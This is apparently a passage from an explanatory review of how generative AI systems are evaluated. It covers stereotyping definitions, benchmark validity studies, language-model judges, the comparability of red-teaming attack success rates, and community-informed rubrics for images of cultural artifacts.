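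More annotators would make the averages steadier but wouldn't fix this. The developers need to decide whether truth matters, which groups to include and which patterns count, and put the answers in the annotators' instructions. Annotators will still disagree about some texts, but the developers can then treat a disagreement as a possible mistake or a gap in the instructions.

### Which outputs to test, and how to summarise them

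A team can define stereotyping perfectly and still get a misleading result if it tests the wrong outputs. The framework's levels cover only the concept, so Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, extended it to three other parts of a measurement task: the instances a team examines, the population they come from, and the amount the team reports, such as an average or a rate. They argue that a team should define all four parts, turn each definition into a procedure and then apply it.

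Their example is ChatSearch, an imaginary search engine that answers questions in conversation. Its developers know it sometimes stereotypes people and want to find out how often.

The population could be responses from ordinary use or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, which developers call red teaming. Suppose a stereotype appears in 12 of 1,000 responses from ordinary use and 150 of 1,000 from red teaming. Both rates may be correct, but a team that reported the red-teaming rate as the rate in ordinary use would give a figure more than 12 times too high.

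An instance could be a response alone or a response together with the question it answers. For example, "Yes, they usually are" seems harmless on its own, but not when the user has asked whether immigrants are lazy.

The amount could be the share of responses that stereotype, here 1.2 percent, or the share of users who ever see a stereotype. If a user reads 100 responses and each has an independent 1.2 percent chance of containing a stereotype, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. The same system therefore looks much worse by the second measure. Both figures are estimates. With 1,000 responses, random sampling will typically put the 1.2 percent off by about 0.3 percentage points.

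Sampling is harder for a system that nobody uses yet. Its developers can't simply reuse questions people typed into another product, because what users type depends on the answers they have just received. Wallach and colleagues suggest simulating users, but the developers would then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows what a team has to specify, but not how to specify it or which properties are worth measuring.

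### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published benchmarks meet such standards. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then answered a set of questions about each one.

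| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence or arguments for its validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, because 47.8 percent of the definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". The first figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the complaint that AI researchers skip definitions. The count also doesn't show how many definitions were detailed enough to guide scoring.

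The percentages are approximate, because reviewers often disagreed. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that score would mean they gave the same answer 76 percent of the time. The review leaves out tests that companies developed but did not publish at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues closely examine GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, but think its developers should have explained more clearly how it relates to "logical reasoning". Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals were in their training data, so a high score on GSM8K can partly reflect memorization.

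### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied convergent and discriminant validation to the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks for problems such as too little difference between models, then calculated how similarly the other 48 ranked the models.

Benchmarks for the same safety property, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. But knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, so the scores give little reason to think the two kinds measure separate abilities.

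In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the scoring method also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-text answers tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure different things. Campbell and Fiske had warned in 1959 about this effect of shared methods.

Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with correlations 0.15 higher on average.

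This is good evidence that a company shouldn't treat a rise in BBQ accuracy as proof of less bias. It is weaker evidence that BBQ measures reasoning. The other bias benchmarks agree poorly among themselves, so comparing BBQ with them is a weak test. General ability may also raise scores on many kinds of test at once, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove its effect. They also point out that safety benchmarks may disagree because they use different but reasonable definitions. Without explicit definitions, nobody can tell whether low agreement comes from those differences or from failed measurement.

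### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question four assumptions behind this practice: that models can stand in for human judges, that they are capable evaluators, that the method scales well, and that it is cheap once all its costs are counted.

Early studies defended model judges mainly by showing that their scores correlated with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may themselves not be valid. A review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation had found vague instructions and definitions that were inconsistent or missing.

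One example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters looked at five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, defined as whether its individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later researchers used the ratings to validate model judges but gave the models different tasks. One study added word choice to the definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another didn't define fluency and asked the models either to choose the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10.

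A model that does well under all these versions may be judging fluency robustly, or it may be ignoring the definitions and scoring general quality, which would correlate with almost any human rating of a summary. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models confuse fluency with relevance and use their own interpretations of the criteria. A researcher could test for this with fluent summaries of the wrong article, which should score high on fluency and low on relevance.

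Model judges also tend to favour answers from models of their own family. This error is particularly harmful in a benchmark because it differs between the groups that the benchmark compares.

The critique is a position paper that relies on earlier studies, many of which tested models that are now out of date. It gives good reasons to validate each judge for its task, but it doesn't show that current judges generally fail.

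### When attack success rates can be compared

In red teaming, testers try to make a system break its safety rules and often report an attack success rate, the share of their goals they achieved. People use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates don't support many of these claims.

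They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. One, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate would fail this condition. Some published comparisons of AI systems have the same problem, because they compare a rate based on one attempt per goal with a rate that counts a goal as achieved if any of 392 attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the first rate will be about 1 percent and the second 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent, for the same system.

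The other condition is that each rate validly measures the quantity it estimates, so the test requests must be ones a safe system should refuse. In one published set, ten requests were supposed to violate a company's rule on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate the rule for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

The judge who decides whether an attempt succeeded also has to make similar errors on both systems. The expected rate is:

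expected rate = (true rate × share of real successes detected) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each.

| System | Real successes detected | Failures wrongly counted | Expected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 76% | 16% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

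System B looks less safe, although the two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Such differences occurred in an earlier study, where judges often mistook one model's style of safe answer for a harmful one.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and correcting for them where they differ. Researchers could do this using human scores for a random sample of each system's answers, just as they can use human scores to correct a model's scores for two parties' ads. Red teaming that only looks for examples of failure doesn't have to meet these conditions, because one real example shows that a failure is possible.

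### From definition to score in 2026

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, applied every step of the framework, from definition to score. To assess whether image generators depict culturally important objects appropriately, they asked people from the communities that use the objects what "appropriately" means. The 27 participants were blind and partially sighted people in Britain and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They discussed six objects, including the guide cane and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala.

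Johnson and colleagues turned the discussions into short lists of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane must have a tip and white sections, and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which sighted people use. An image counted as appropriate only if it met every criterion. The researchers scored 300 images from five generators and judged 40 percent of the guide canes appropriate but none of the racing boats.

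They also had GPT-4o apply the same criteria. It agreed with the human scorer on 78 to 88 percent of the images, depending on the object. But most images were inappropriate, so a program that rejected every image would have agreed with the scorer at least as often as GPT-4o did on five of the six objects.

| Object | Human: appropriate | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from rejecting every image |
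| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

A scorer that rejected everything would be useless for finding good images, so GPT-4o isn't worse than that in every sense. But its scores would give a poor estimate of how often generators succeed, since it passed 17 percent of the boats and the human scorer passed none. Because the criteria were separate, Johnson and colleagues could see where GPT-4o failed. Many of its worst errors concerned shapes and spatial arrangements. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may do better with the same criteria.

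The definitions have weaker support than the scoring. They matched the participants' majority verdict on over 80 percent of the workshop images, but those verdicts had helped to produce the definitions. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test needs new images and new judgments.

### Is a definition needed if the score predicts something useful?

If a benchmark score predicts how many customer complaints a model will resolve, a company choosing a model for that job can use the score and might not care what "reasoning" means. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 cases in education, medicine, software and law where good benchmark scores did not lead to practical benefits, and argues that evaluators should measure those benefits directly.

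This is a good argument against measuring reasoning when someone only needs to predict complaints. But the company still has to define a resolved complaint, and a customer who gives up may look the same in its records as one who is satisfied. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* itself introduces another construct, usefulness, which it defines as the change in what a person can do after sustained use of a system.

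Jacobs and Wallach describe a case where prediction without a good definition did harm. American health systems used programs to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these programs predicted future costs as a substitute for need. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so the programs underestimated their needs, and more accurate predictions of cost would not have corrected this. In one program that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black.

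### Do definitions take too long?

Jacobs and Wallach admit that checking validity can take a lot of time, and a model may be obsolete before its evaluators agree on a definition. Wallach and colleagues reply that someone who already thinks about their assumptions has little extra work to do. That is too optimistic for a concept like stereotyping, because the work includes finding out what other people mean by it.

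A definition can remain useful after the models it was first used on are replaced. Johnson and colleagues developed criteria by showing participants images from two generators, then used those criteria to find errors in images from newer ones. The team has to check the instrument again when the models change, but doesn't have to redefine what a guide cane looks like.

AI might also write the first draft of a concept's definition. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, once from a single prompt and once through a simulated discussion among experts. A human expert on each concept then rated both drafts and a definition adapted from published research. For empathy, the single-prompt draft scored 4 out of 5 for clarity, the simulated-discussion draft 1 and the adapted definition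 2. For hate-based rhetoric, all three scored 1.

These scores are only suggestive, because each concept had one expert and both experts were co-authors. Each expert spent about 15 hours on the evaluation, so drafting is only part of the work. A quick draft can also be wrong in ways that only users would notice. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o for criteria for a braille notetaker, it required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

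### Can a definition settle a dispute silently?

When a team turns a disputed definition into a score, readers may forget the dispute. A table of "fairness" scores for courtroom software would look like a finding even if it rested on one side's view of fairness.

Wallach and colleagues reply that every measurement involves such a choice and that writing it down lets people challenge it. The stereotyping benchmarks support their argument, since without a detailed definition, anonymous crowdworkers made the choice instead. But a written definition helps only people who read it and have some power to change it.

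Using only criteria that participants broadly agree on can also hide a dispute. Johnson and colleagues left out criteria on which their participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. An image of a cane with red tape can therefore pass, so in practice the scoring follows the view of the participants who accepted the tape. They acknowledge that leaving out disputed criteria is a value judgement, and they report the disagreement, but someone who sees only the final percentages would not know about it. The researchers could also have scored the canes under both rules to see how much the dispute affected the result, and reported both percentages if they were far apart.
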